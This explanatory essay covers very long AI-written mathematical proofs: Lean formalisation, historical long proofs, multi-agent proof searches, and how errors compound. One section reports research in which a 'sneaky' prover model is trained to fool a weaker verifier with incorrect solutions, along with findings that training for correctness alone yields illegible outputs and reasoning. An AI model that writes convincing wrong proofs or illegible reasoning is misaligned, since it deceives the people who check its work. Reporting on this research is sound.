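# Very long proofs written by language models: errors, self-assessment and trust

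## What it means to check a proof, and what changes when the proof is very long

A mathematical proof derives a statement from axioms, definitions and established results. For most of the history of mathematics, people wrote proofs and other people read them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs too, and some run to hundreds or tens of thousands of pages, or to millions of lines of code. Nobody will read such a proof from beginning to end. Whether we should believe it depends on what checking a proof involves and how much of that work a computer can do.

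### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is, on average, somewhat shorter than a word. The model takes in the text so far, including the user's request and its own reply, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A page of mathematics takes many hundreds of these rounds. The probabilities come from training, first on an enormous body of existing writing and then on tasks where good answers earn a reward.

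Nothing in this loop tests whether a sentence follows from the sentences before it. The same calculation produces valid and false steps, and a false step can get a high probability if it resembles what usually comes at that point in a proof. The model can examine an earlier passage by writing more text about it, and current models do a great deal of this before they answer, but that text comes from the same source. A model can also take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, its context window, and a long enough proof will not fit.

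### One theorem, written twice

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A textbook would prove it in two lines:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2m and b = 2n for some integers m and n, so a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even.

This is a natural-language proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose and formulas for a reader to judge. Its two lines leave out the definition of "even" (twice some integer), the rule that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n), and the fact that m + n is itself an integer. Anyone who remembers school algebra fills these in without noticing. The gaps in research papers are much wider. *Formal Proof*, a 2008 survey by Thomas Hales, describes traditional proofs as leaving out routine steps, presuming a great deal of background, and relying on intuition wherever a trained mathematician could replace it with a rigorous argument. So a reader who approves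 such a proof is also vouching for the steps it leaves out.

A formal proof leaves no such steps. Harrison (2008) defines it as a proof in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed repertoire of moves, so that a mechanical process can verify it. Here is the same theorem in Lean, the language in which most AI-written formal proofs now appear:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Int)
    (ha : ∃ m : Int, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n : Int, b = 2 * n) :
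    ∃ k : Int, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Int.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines, up to `:=`, are the statement that if a is twice some integer m and b is twice some integer n, then a + b is twice some integer k. The last three lines are the proof. They extract m and n from the two assumptions, give m + n as the required k, and justify the equation by substituting for a and b and then applying `Int.mul_add`. This is the library's name for the rule that a reader of the textbook version supplies from memory, and Lean rejects the proof if the name is deleted.

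Lean expands these lines into a complete chain of elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks the chain and accepts or rejects it. The kernel is the part that people have to trust. It applies the same rules whether the proof was written by a professor, a language model or a random search. In HOL Light, an older proof assistant, the kernel has ten rules of inference and, by Hales's count, fewer than 500 lines, which is short enough for logicians to study line by line.

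In 1954 Martin Davis programmed a decision procedure for the arithmetic of addition on the vacuum-tube computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The program ran poorly, and its "great triumph", as Davis recalls in *Early History of ATP*, was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a formal proof that David Hilbert proposed about a century ago. A proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Nesterov adds that, as far as he knows, no mathematician has submitted an article that sticks to this system. Such proofs were too long to be practical. The French group that published under the name Bourbaki considered writing mathematics out formally to be "absolutely unrealizable", and Hales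 cites a calculation that the number 1 alone, written in Bourbaki's basic symbols, needs over four trillion of them.

Better-designed languages, computers and shared libraries removed that obstacle, slowly at first. In 2008, according to Hales, formalising one page of a textbook took a week of human labour. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's main library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. The article also describes how autoformalisation, in which an AI system reads a paper and writes out the formal proof, became practical during 2026. Anthropic's system produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

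### The statement and the proof

Mathematicians use the word "theorem" both for a claim and for the claim together with its proof. The difference matters in formal proofs because the kernel checks whether the proof establishes the statement as written, not whether the statement matches what the writer meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

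That slip would do little harm, because every attempt to prove the statement would fail. An error that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If someone defined "even" so that every integer qualified, the kernel would accept a very easy proof of the theorem about sums, but we would learn nothing about even numbers from it.

Someone who wants to rely on a formal proof has to read the statement and every definition it uses, but can leave checking the proof to the kernel. This saves a great deal of reading when the statement is short and the proof is several million lines long. It helps less when the definitions themselves run to thousands of lines.

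### Truth, soundness and understanding

A person who reads the textbook proof above once can confirm that the theorem is true and the written argument is sound, and can understand why the theorem holds. With longer proofs, some of these can hold without the others, so it is useful to ask about each separately.

People can believe a true theorem for years because of an unsound proof, even though only a sound proof guarantees that the theorem is true. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof of the four-colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kempe swapped two colours within connected patches of the map, but overlooked that one swap can disrupt the patch needed for the next. As Georges Gonthier recounts in *Formal Proof*, a companion to Hales's survey, it took ten years for anyone to spot the error and almost a century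 to repair it.

Mathematicians can also prove a theorem before they fully understand it. Robin Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* in 1998 that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", though it had been proved two decades earlier and Thomas had since co-authored a simpler proof. Mathematical understanding is hard to define, but it includes being able to say which ideas make the argument work and to use them elsewhere.

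The answers varied widely across three AI-assisted results from November 2026. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) listed them in decreasing order of how "digested" they were.

- Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time even when no outside force acts on the fluid. They wrote a paper that people can read, and there is a Lean version.
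- Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. This also has a Lean version. The paper is readable in a technical sense and its strategy is broadly clear: compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao thought it still needed work before it would count as a properly written proof.
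- Alpöge, using an internal AI model, produced an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about functions closely tied to the prime numbers. It exists only as Lean code.

The three results are equally well supported as true, since each has a formal proof. For the two fluid results, the soundness of the paper and of the Lean proof are separate questions, because the paper can contain a mistake even when the formal proof is correct. The Riemann hypothesis has only the code. The main difference between the results is how easily mathematicians can understand the proofs. They can study the Euler paper today, but for the Riemann hypothesis they were still trying to extract the strategy from the code, which Tao expected to take some time.

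### Long proofs before AI

Long proofs are hard to read even when no computer is involved. Frederick Almgren's "Big Paper" in geometry, on the smoothness of higher-dimensional soap films, was 1,728 pages long in preprint. Almgren spent over a decade on it, and it was published in 2000. In his 2008 survey, Hales wrote that he would feel lucky to work through it in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were reason enough to cite it. Most mathematicians who rely on a very long proof are in the same position and have to trust other people's reading of it.

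The four-colour theorem added a second difficulty, because part of its proof was done by computer. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing all possible maps to 1,834 configurations, which took a computer more than a thousand hours to check. Another part of the argument filled over 400 pages of microfiche, which they checked by hand with help from Haken's daughter. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40 per cent of that part for his master's thesis and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken corrected in a book in 1989. Gonthier points out that running a program again is weak evidence that its result is correct, because it repeats any mistake the programmer made.

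Gonthier's group set out in 2000 to prove formally that part of the code from a later, shorter version of the proof was correct. They proved that the code met its specification, but then had to ask whether the specification itself was right. Gonthier thought the only way to settle this was to formalise the whole theorem, which they finished doing in 2005 in a proof assistant called Coq. The work also produced new mathematics, because spelling out every step forced them to look for symmetries and simplifications. They gained this by writing the formal proof themselves, and it is far from obvious that anyone would benefit in the same way if an AI system wrote it.

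Referees gave up checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the cannonball pyramid, which fills about 74 per cent of it. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, with 300 pages of text and a large body of computer code, about forty thousand lines according to Hales's survey. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) gives higher figures, with well over fifty thousand lines for Hales's calculations alone and another 137,000 for Ferguson's.

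Twelve referees spent years reviewing the proof of the Kepler conjecture before they "became exhausted and quit" (Hales, 2024, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*). According to an editor's letter reproduced in the 2008 survey, they had tested many individual claims, some of which took weeks, and found them all correct. They had not been able to certify the proof as a whole, and never would, because they had run out of energy. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, based on those spot checks and a general conviction that the approach was right.

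The conviction was justified, but one argument in the published proof was incomplete. Hales's group found the gap while preparing a more detailed edition and supplied the missing part in the 2009 paper. By then Hales had started a project to formalise the whole proof. It ended in 2014 with about half a million lines of proof scripts, after an estimated twenty person-years of work by a large international team. Checking the main part takes about five hours on a laptop, and checking the inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

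Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, report that their work corrected hundreds of small errors. The computer check confirmed the conjecture. However, the team had formalised a thoroughly rewritten proof, based on a different way of dividing up space, so they could not claim that the original proof, which the referees had struggled with, was free of error.

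The longest of these proofs is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, the collection of symmetries of some object, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem sorts them into eighteen infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Daniel Gorenstein (1978) told an international congress that the proof was nearly complete and would fill at least 5,000 journal pages, of which perhaps 80 per cent already existed. Both estimates were optimistic, as the last major piece came out in 2004 and the total reached roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 authors.

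No referee ever had the whole proof to review. Some of the articles that make it up cited others that never appeared, as Ronald Solomon notes in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a 2018 progress report on an effort to rewrite the proof in one place. Solomon and colleagues began that effort in 1982 and had published seven of a planned twelve volumes by the time of the report.

In October 2026, the company Axiom released a formal proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the faults they found in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and forgotten assumptions. But in 34 places the formal proof had to depart notably from the published record. The most substantial departure involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where *The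 Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, takes a different route. The formal proof confirmed the theorem, but the literature behind it contained real gaps that specialists had tolerated for decades.

The statement the kernel accepted, though, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. In November 2026, Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and thought the best evidence that the statement was the right one was that Axiom's code had proved it.

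## How models come to write proofs longer than they can re-read

None of the agents that wrote Axiom's 43.1 million lines of Lean ever had more than a small fraction of them in its context window. A model writes a proof this long over many separate runs. Software passes pieces of the work from one run to the next, and some information is lost each time.

### From one reply to thousands of agents

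Developers run a language model as an agent to get more than a single reply out of it. The model writes a command, for example to open a file, do a calculation or compile a Lean proof. Software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop can repeat for days. Anthropic's model Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem this way in August 2026, working "largely autonomously" by Anthropic's account.

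In another run from the same month, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it found a weaker result about the Riemann zeta function as an unintended by-product. In the first session it tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. In the second it coordinated about 60 subagents (further copies of the model, each with its own task and context window), ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of small programs and downloaded 54 papers. Claude wrote 31 million tokens over the two sessions. The resulting paper has about 35 pages, or 21,000 tokens assuming 600 tokens a page, so Claude wrote roughly 1,500 tokens for each one in the paper.

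Most attempts fail, so the system makes many and keeps those that pass some test. It discards the rest, usually along with the reasons they failed, unless an agent has recorded them. The surviving proof is only as reliable as the test it passed, and Lean's kernel is a much stricter test than a second language model reading prose.

Agents work in parallel to save time. Each has only its own context window and gets information about the others' work through messages and shared files. Two agents may therefore prove the same lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove the main one) or define the same object in slightly different ways without anyone noticing. A coordinating agent helps, but it mostly reads reports about the proofs rather than the proofs themselves.

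Finished lemmas go into files. A later agent loads a lemma's statement and relies on it without loading the proof, much as mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. Very long proofs depend on agents being able to do this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* charts the progress of the 11-day run by the cumulative number of theorems proved. But without the lemma's proof, the later agent has no information about how the lemma works or which close variants of it are false.

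An agent that uses another agent's result may also get its conditions wrong. Suppose one agent proves a bound for every n above 100, and another applies it at n = 50. In Lean, the second agent's file will not compile, because applying the bound requires a proof that n is above 100. In a natural-language proof, only a reader who remembers the condition will catch the mistake.

In the last step, when an agent's context window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise its work so far, then starts a new window with the summary in place of the original text. The agent loses anything the summary omits, unless it is also saved in a file that the agent has some reason to reopen. A line such as "the main estimate is proved" may refer to a complete proof or to one that skipped a case as routine, and the agent cannot tell which from that line.

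By 2025 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered models with context windows of about a million tokens, enough for more than 1,600 pages, but models do not use all of that space equally well. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Yufeng Du and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, using longer and longer inputs that still fell well within the advertised windows. Accuracy fell by 14 to 85 per cent, even when the models could repeat back every relevant fact, and it still fell when the added material was blank space. Newer models may lose less, but the result gives developers a reason to keep each agent's task small and its window fairly empty, and so to split a long proof into even more pieces.

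### Navier–Stokes: 130 billion tokens for about 100 pages

For roughly 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations could develop a singularity in finite time, meaning a point where quantities such as speed become infinite. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

On 1 September 2026 researchers at OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the ones still open. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents running at once in groups. Agents could message others in their group, and different groups started from different variants of the problem. After about 88 hours they had a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts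 on the fluid. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version, but the Lean proof turned out not to match the written one.

OpenAI says the search used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens on this problem alone, figures that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

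OpenAI told Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on closely related problems, that the proof was about 100 pages long. At 600 tokens a page, that is 60,000 tokens. The agents wrote 130 billion tokens in total, or some two million for each token in the proof. A single model can easily re-read the proof, but not the search that produced it. If the work was spread evenly over 10,000 agents, each wrote 13 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window thirteen times. The agents sent only about one message for every 48,000 tokens of output, so unless the messages were very long, most of what an agent wrote never reached any other agent.

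How much people steered this search is less clear. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says that they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI researchers at first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement. Later in the same call, he learned that a whole team had been involved, had started with the version of the problem without an outside force, and had first given the model easier problems. Buckmaster had been putting his own drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked whether the model had had access to them. The researchers told him that it did not look up user data. He says that he does not know whether anyone used his data and is not accusing anyone.

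### The proof that Buckmaster received

Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had been working privately on simpler relatives of the Navier–Stokes equations, with help from Claude and Codex. Progress was slow for most of a year. Then, on 15 August 2026, they obtained a model-written proof that singularities can form in two of these, the Boussinesq equations and the three-dimensional Euler equations, under a smooth external force.

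Buckmaster called the first model-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". It took them a week to establish that the result was right, which they did by verifying the proof in Lean on 22 August. They then worked around the clock to understand the proof and make it readable, but had not finished more than two weeks later, in early September, when rumours about their work pushed them into publishing. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the papers and described the Euler write-up as "AI slop".

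The idea behind the proof is not especially long. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it after a half-hour telephone conversation with Buckmaster. The strategy goes back to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Write the equation as N(u) = f, where u is the flow, f is the outside force and N stands for the law of motion. Start with a smooth flow u₀ and the force f₀ that produces it. Then add a small, rapidly oscillating correction v, so that

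N(u₀ + v) = f₀ + g,

where g is the extra force that the correction requires. The aim is to choose v so that it makes the flow noticeably rougher while g stays tiny, which means that N(u₀ + v) and N(u₀) have to be almost equal. Repeat this with corrections that oscillate faster and faster, each starting closer to the moment of breakdown. In the limit the flow becomes singular, but the total force remains smooth.

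All the difficulty lies in finding corrections that work and bounding the errors, and a write-up has to deal with every bound. A human author would normally explain the strategy first, then say which estimates the argument depends on and which are routine. Tao reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster called their original draft "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics".

### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines and no paper

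The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero of this function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis extends this to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

Alpöge's proof of both grew out of a long exchange with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his announcement, whose timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta, who contrasts months of repeated, expert-guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's results that October.

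The proof adapts Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of an equation over a finite number system. In the simplest version, one constructs a nonzero polynomial of degree D that has a root of multiplicity at least M at every solution, as (x − a)ᴹ does at a. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counted with multiplicity, so there are at most D/M solutions, and a larger M gives a sharper bound. One proves that a root has high multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial. The analogy with whole numbers fails at this step, because there is no obvious way to differentiate a number such as 12.

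Alpöge had ideas from a simpler setting for getting around this, and says he guided the work to the right analogue. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. For a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to X, the chain would have length √X. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that would astonish other mathematicians, and admits he has little mastery of the theory behind it. By the end Claude was supplying most of the technique, and Alpöge could not have written a proper paper without first learning a lot of mathematics.

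He announced the result on 20 November and released only Lean code. The code has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that it proves the Riemann hypothesis. According to pengowray's interactive map of the code, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two of the files state the theorems and derive them from results in the other 175,185. The Chinese technology writer Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one file contained any comments for a human reader.

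Alpöge had a prose version, but he wrote that it would be inappropriate to post such an "unreadable travesty", and in a footnote he put its length at more than 250,000 pages. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) repeated the figure as fact, and so did Torres. On 23 November Alpöge said that the figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

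Even the corrected figure of 60,000 pages is poor evidence of how much room the argument needs. Alpöge explained that he had not expected to get anything readable, and so had set out to make the text as long as possible, working from the Lean code. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end", he added. By his description, the document's first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. A formal proof has to include this kind of step, but no mathematician would write it down.

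At 600 tokens a page, a 60,000-page proof would come to 36 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 36 times. A window ten times as large would still hold little more than a quarter of the text. A model could read the whole proof in parts, but if a step on page 50,000 relied on a condition from page 200, the model would never have both in its context window unless something had carried the condition forward. A person reading ten pages a day would need 6,000 days, or over sixteen years.

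### Why the text does not get shorter

Some of this length was needed because Lean's library lacked some of the mathematics that the proofs rely on. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and Claude's formal proof has about 100,000 lines for each of those pages. Wiles could cite a large body of published mathematics, but Claude had to supply much of it in Lean. For the Riemann proof, Jay reports that the final argument uses only 6.6 per cent of the code and that the rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean.

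The tools may have taken up so much room because the agent had little reason to shorten them. The kernel checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of its length, and ignores comments. An agent that has to get a lemma past the kernel can therefore stop at the first version that compiles. Looking for a shorter version, or giving the parts sensible names, uses more tokens without changing the result. Human authors, by contrast, have to persuade referees, who tire, and they generally want people to use their work. They also get bored, so a mathematician who found herself writing out nearly the same argument for the fortieth time would look for a general lemma.

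Training a model only to reach correct answers can make its solutions harder to follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found this in experiments with grade-school word problems, published in 2024 as *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The model's accuracy rose with training, but people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions as in judging ones from a less heavily trained model.

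The team then tried to train for clarity too. They had a strong model, the prover, write solutions for a much weaker model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it played a "sneaky" role. The incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier went into its next round of training, and over several rounds it became harder to fool. People working in a hurry also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the prover's training used no human judgements. Making solutions easier for a weak model to check apparently made them easier for people to check as well.

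The helpful prover did not become as accurate as the model trained for correctness alone, a gap the team called a legibility tax. The experiments are also old by now, and their solutions were a few lines long. A weak model that can follow a few lines of arithmetic may be no use as a stand-in for someone reading hundreds of pages of number theory, so it is hard to say how well the remedy would work for long proofs. The problem seems more likely to carry over, since a developer who rewards a model only for proofs that compile is training for correctness alone.

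Later work found something similar in the "reasoning" text that models write before they answer. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero, which it had rewarded for correct answers and for keeping to a set layout, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, performance dropped slightly. Later that year, Arun Jose examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Most, though not Claude, wrote partly unintelligible reasoning and then gave readable final answers.

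The garbled passages may not have helped. When Jose had a model answer the same question many times, the less legible attempts were no more accurate than the others. The garbled text may be mostly a by-product of training. Whether or not it helped, readers can't infer from a tidy final proof that the model's earlier work was also tidy.

Even so, Claude seems to have been able to shorten the Riemann proof enormously once people asked it to. A group of volunteers tried to shorten the code by automatically deleting everything that the final theorems did not use. According to Jay, this removed only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Nearly all of the 17 million lines were used in the proof as it stood, so cutting it down meant finding shorter ways to prove the same things. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version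 they had rewritten with Claude. Rubinstein lists two editions, a readable one of 300,000 lines and a compact one of 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original.

Jay estimated from the compact edition that a readable account might need fewer than 1,300 pages, but the calculation treated the joke about 250,000 pages as a real page count. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310, which is almost certainly too low because code written to be as short as possible fits far more into each line. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a prose guide to the proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the original Riemann hypothesis, and the draft of 22 November already ran to 265 pages. The central inequality still depended on thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which the guide proved outright.

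## How small errors add up over a long derivation

A 60,000-page proof contains a great many steps, and one wrong step can be enough to spoil it. The simplest estimate of the danger treats the proof as n steps, all of them necessary, and assumes that each is wrong with the same probability p, whatever happens at the others. One step is then right with probability 1 − p, two steps are both right with probability (1 − p)², and the whole proof is sound with probability

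(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gets one step in a thousand wrong, p is 0.001. A proof of 1,000 steps then has about a 37 per cent chance of being sound, and a proof of 10,000 steps has about a 0.005 per cent chance, or one in 22,000. For small p, the chance that a proof of n steps is sound is very close to e^(−np), so it depends mainly on np, the expected number of errors. The shorter proof has one expected error and the longer one has ten.

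If a reviewer finds and correctly repairs 99 per cent of the errors in the longer proof, the expected number falls from ten to 0.1, and the chance that the proof is sound rises to about 90 per cent. If the reviewer finds and repairs only 90 per cent, one error remains on average, and the chance is 37 per cent. The table uses the same error rate of one step in a thousand.

| Steps | No check | Check repairs 90% of errors | Check repairs 99% of errors |
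|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 0.005% |

At 20 steps a page, the 60,000-page version of the Riemann proof would have 1.2 million steps. To have a 90 per cent chance of being sound, it would need an error rate after checking of about one in eleven million steps.

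### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the chance that no step is wrong, but a theorem can be true even if its proof has wrong steps. The published proofs of the Kepler conjecture and of the classification of finite simple groups both had faults, but the theorems stood because the faults could be repaired. Other faults are more serious. Nobody could repair Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for almost a century, and a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October 2026, a day after releasing them.

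How much damage an error does depends on where it is. A proof is a network of lemmas, in which some lemmas are used to prove others. If every step is necessary, the formula gives 10,000 steps in a single line the same chance of being free of error as 10,000 steps spread over a hundred lemmas. But the shape of the network matters a great deal for repairs. If a lemma is true and only its proof is faulty, someone can replace that proof without changing anything else. If the lemma is false, every result that uses it is in doubt, which may mean one special case or nearly the whole argument.

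A false lemma can also be harmless. Suppose a model claims that some quantity is below 10 when it is really below 50, and the rest of the argument only needs it to be below 1,000. The lemma is wrong, but a corrected version will still support the argument. Some steps may not matter at all, because the final theorem never uses them. The attempt to trim the Riemann proof's code showed that it had few such steps.

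Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a proof has 9,990 routine steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and ten hard ones, each with a 5 per cent chance. The proof has about a 59 per cent chance of being sound, and almost all the risk comes from the ten hard steps. An expert who could find those ten and check them perfectly would raise the chance to 99 per cent while reading a thousandth of the proof. Referees try to do roughly this, but they need to be able to tell which steps are hard, and they are used to judging that in proofs written by people.

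Finally, errors are not independent. A model that starts from the wrong definition of a term may go wrong everywhere the term appears. If errors always came in groups of ten, a 1,000-step proof with the same average error rate would be sound 90 per cent of the time, since the same number of errors would fall in fewer proofs. In the table, a reviewer is equally likely to catch any error, but a second language model may miss exactly the errors that the first one makes.

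### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's error rate can also change as it works. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no mathematical insight. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

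The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 per cent a turn to produce that result, far more than the model's error rate on the first turn. Turn-by-turn measurements also showed that accuracy fell as the task went on.

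The text in the context window was getting longer and filling up with the model's own mistakes, and either could have lowered accuracy. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone had some effect, but the largest models stayed nearly perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy dropped for all these models, and the drop grew with the share of errors. Larger models were no less affected. This is likely because a model learns in training to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong answers probably continues with another one.

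Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did not have it, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read these models' reasoning and found that they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history helped the ordinary models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

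The leading models have now all learned to reason in this way, so this effect is probably weaker in today's long proofs. But later steps in a proof still depend on earlier ones. A model adding up numbers can start again from the list of words, whereas an agent working on page 50,000 has to take hundreds of earlier lemmas as given. If one of them is false, the agent can reason correctly from there and still reach a false conclusion.

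The same study measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one go and still be right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions. These were the best models of 2025, and adding two-digit numbers is much easier than completing a step in a research proof.

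Small gains in accuracy matter a great deal in long tasks. A model with a constant error rate p per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing about 0.69/p steps without an error. That is about 69 steps for a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, and about 693 for one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The two models would score almost the same on a test with short questions.

### Failure rates and time horizons

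A research proof has no exact number of steps, since what counts as a single step depends on the reader. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR arrived at these figures for 228 software tasks. Several engineers attempted each task, typically making about four attempts between them, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29 per cent of tasks that had no usable measurement. Each model then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve of the model's success rate against human time to find the time at which it crossed 50 per cent. For GPT-4, released in 2023, that time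 was 4 minutes.

The best public models have now reached a time horizon of 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

A 50 per cent success rate is far too low for a lemma that the rest of a proof depends on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to convert the 50 per cent horizon to other success rates. It assumes that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50 per cent horizon T is then a half-life, and a task of length t succeeds with probability

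2^(−t/T).

This is the same formula as for proof steps, with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two. Setting the probability to 0.9 and solving for t gives a 90 per cent horizon of about 0.15T, where T is the 50 per cent horizon. A 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours implies a horizon of about 4 hours at 90 per cent and a little under 24 minutes at 99 per cent.

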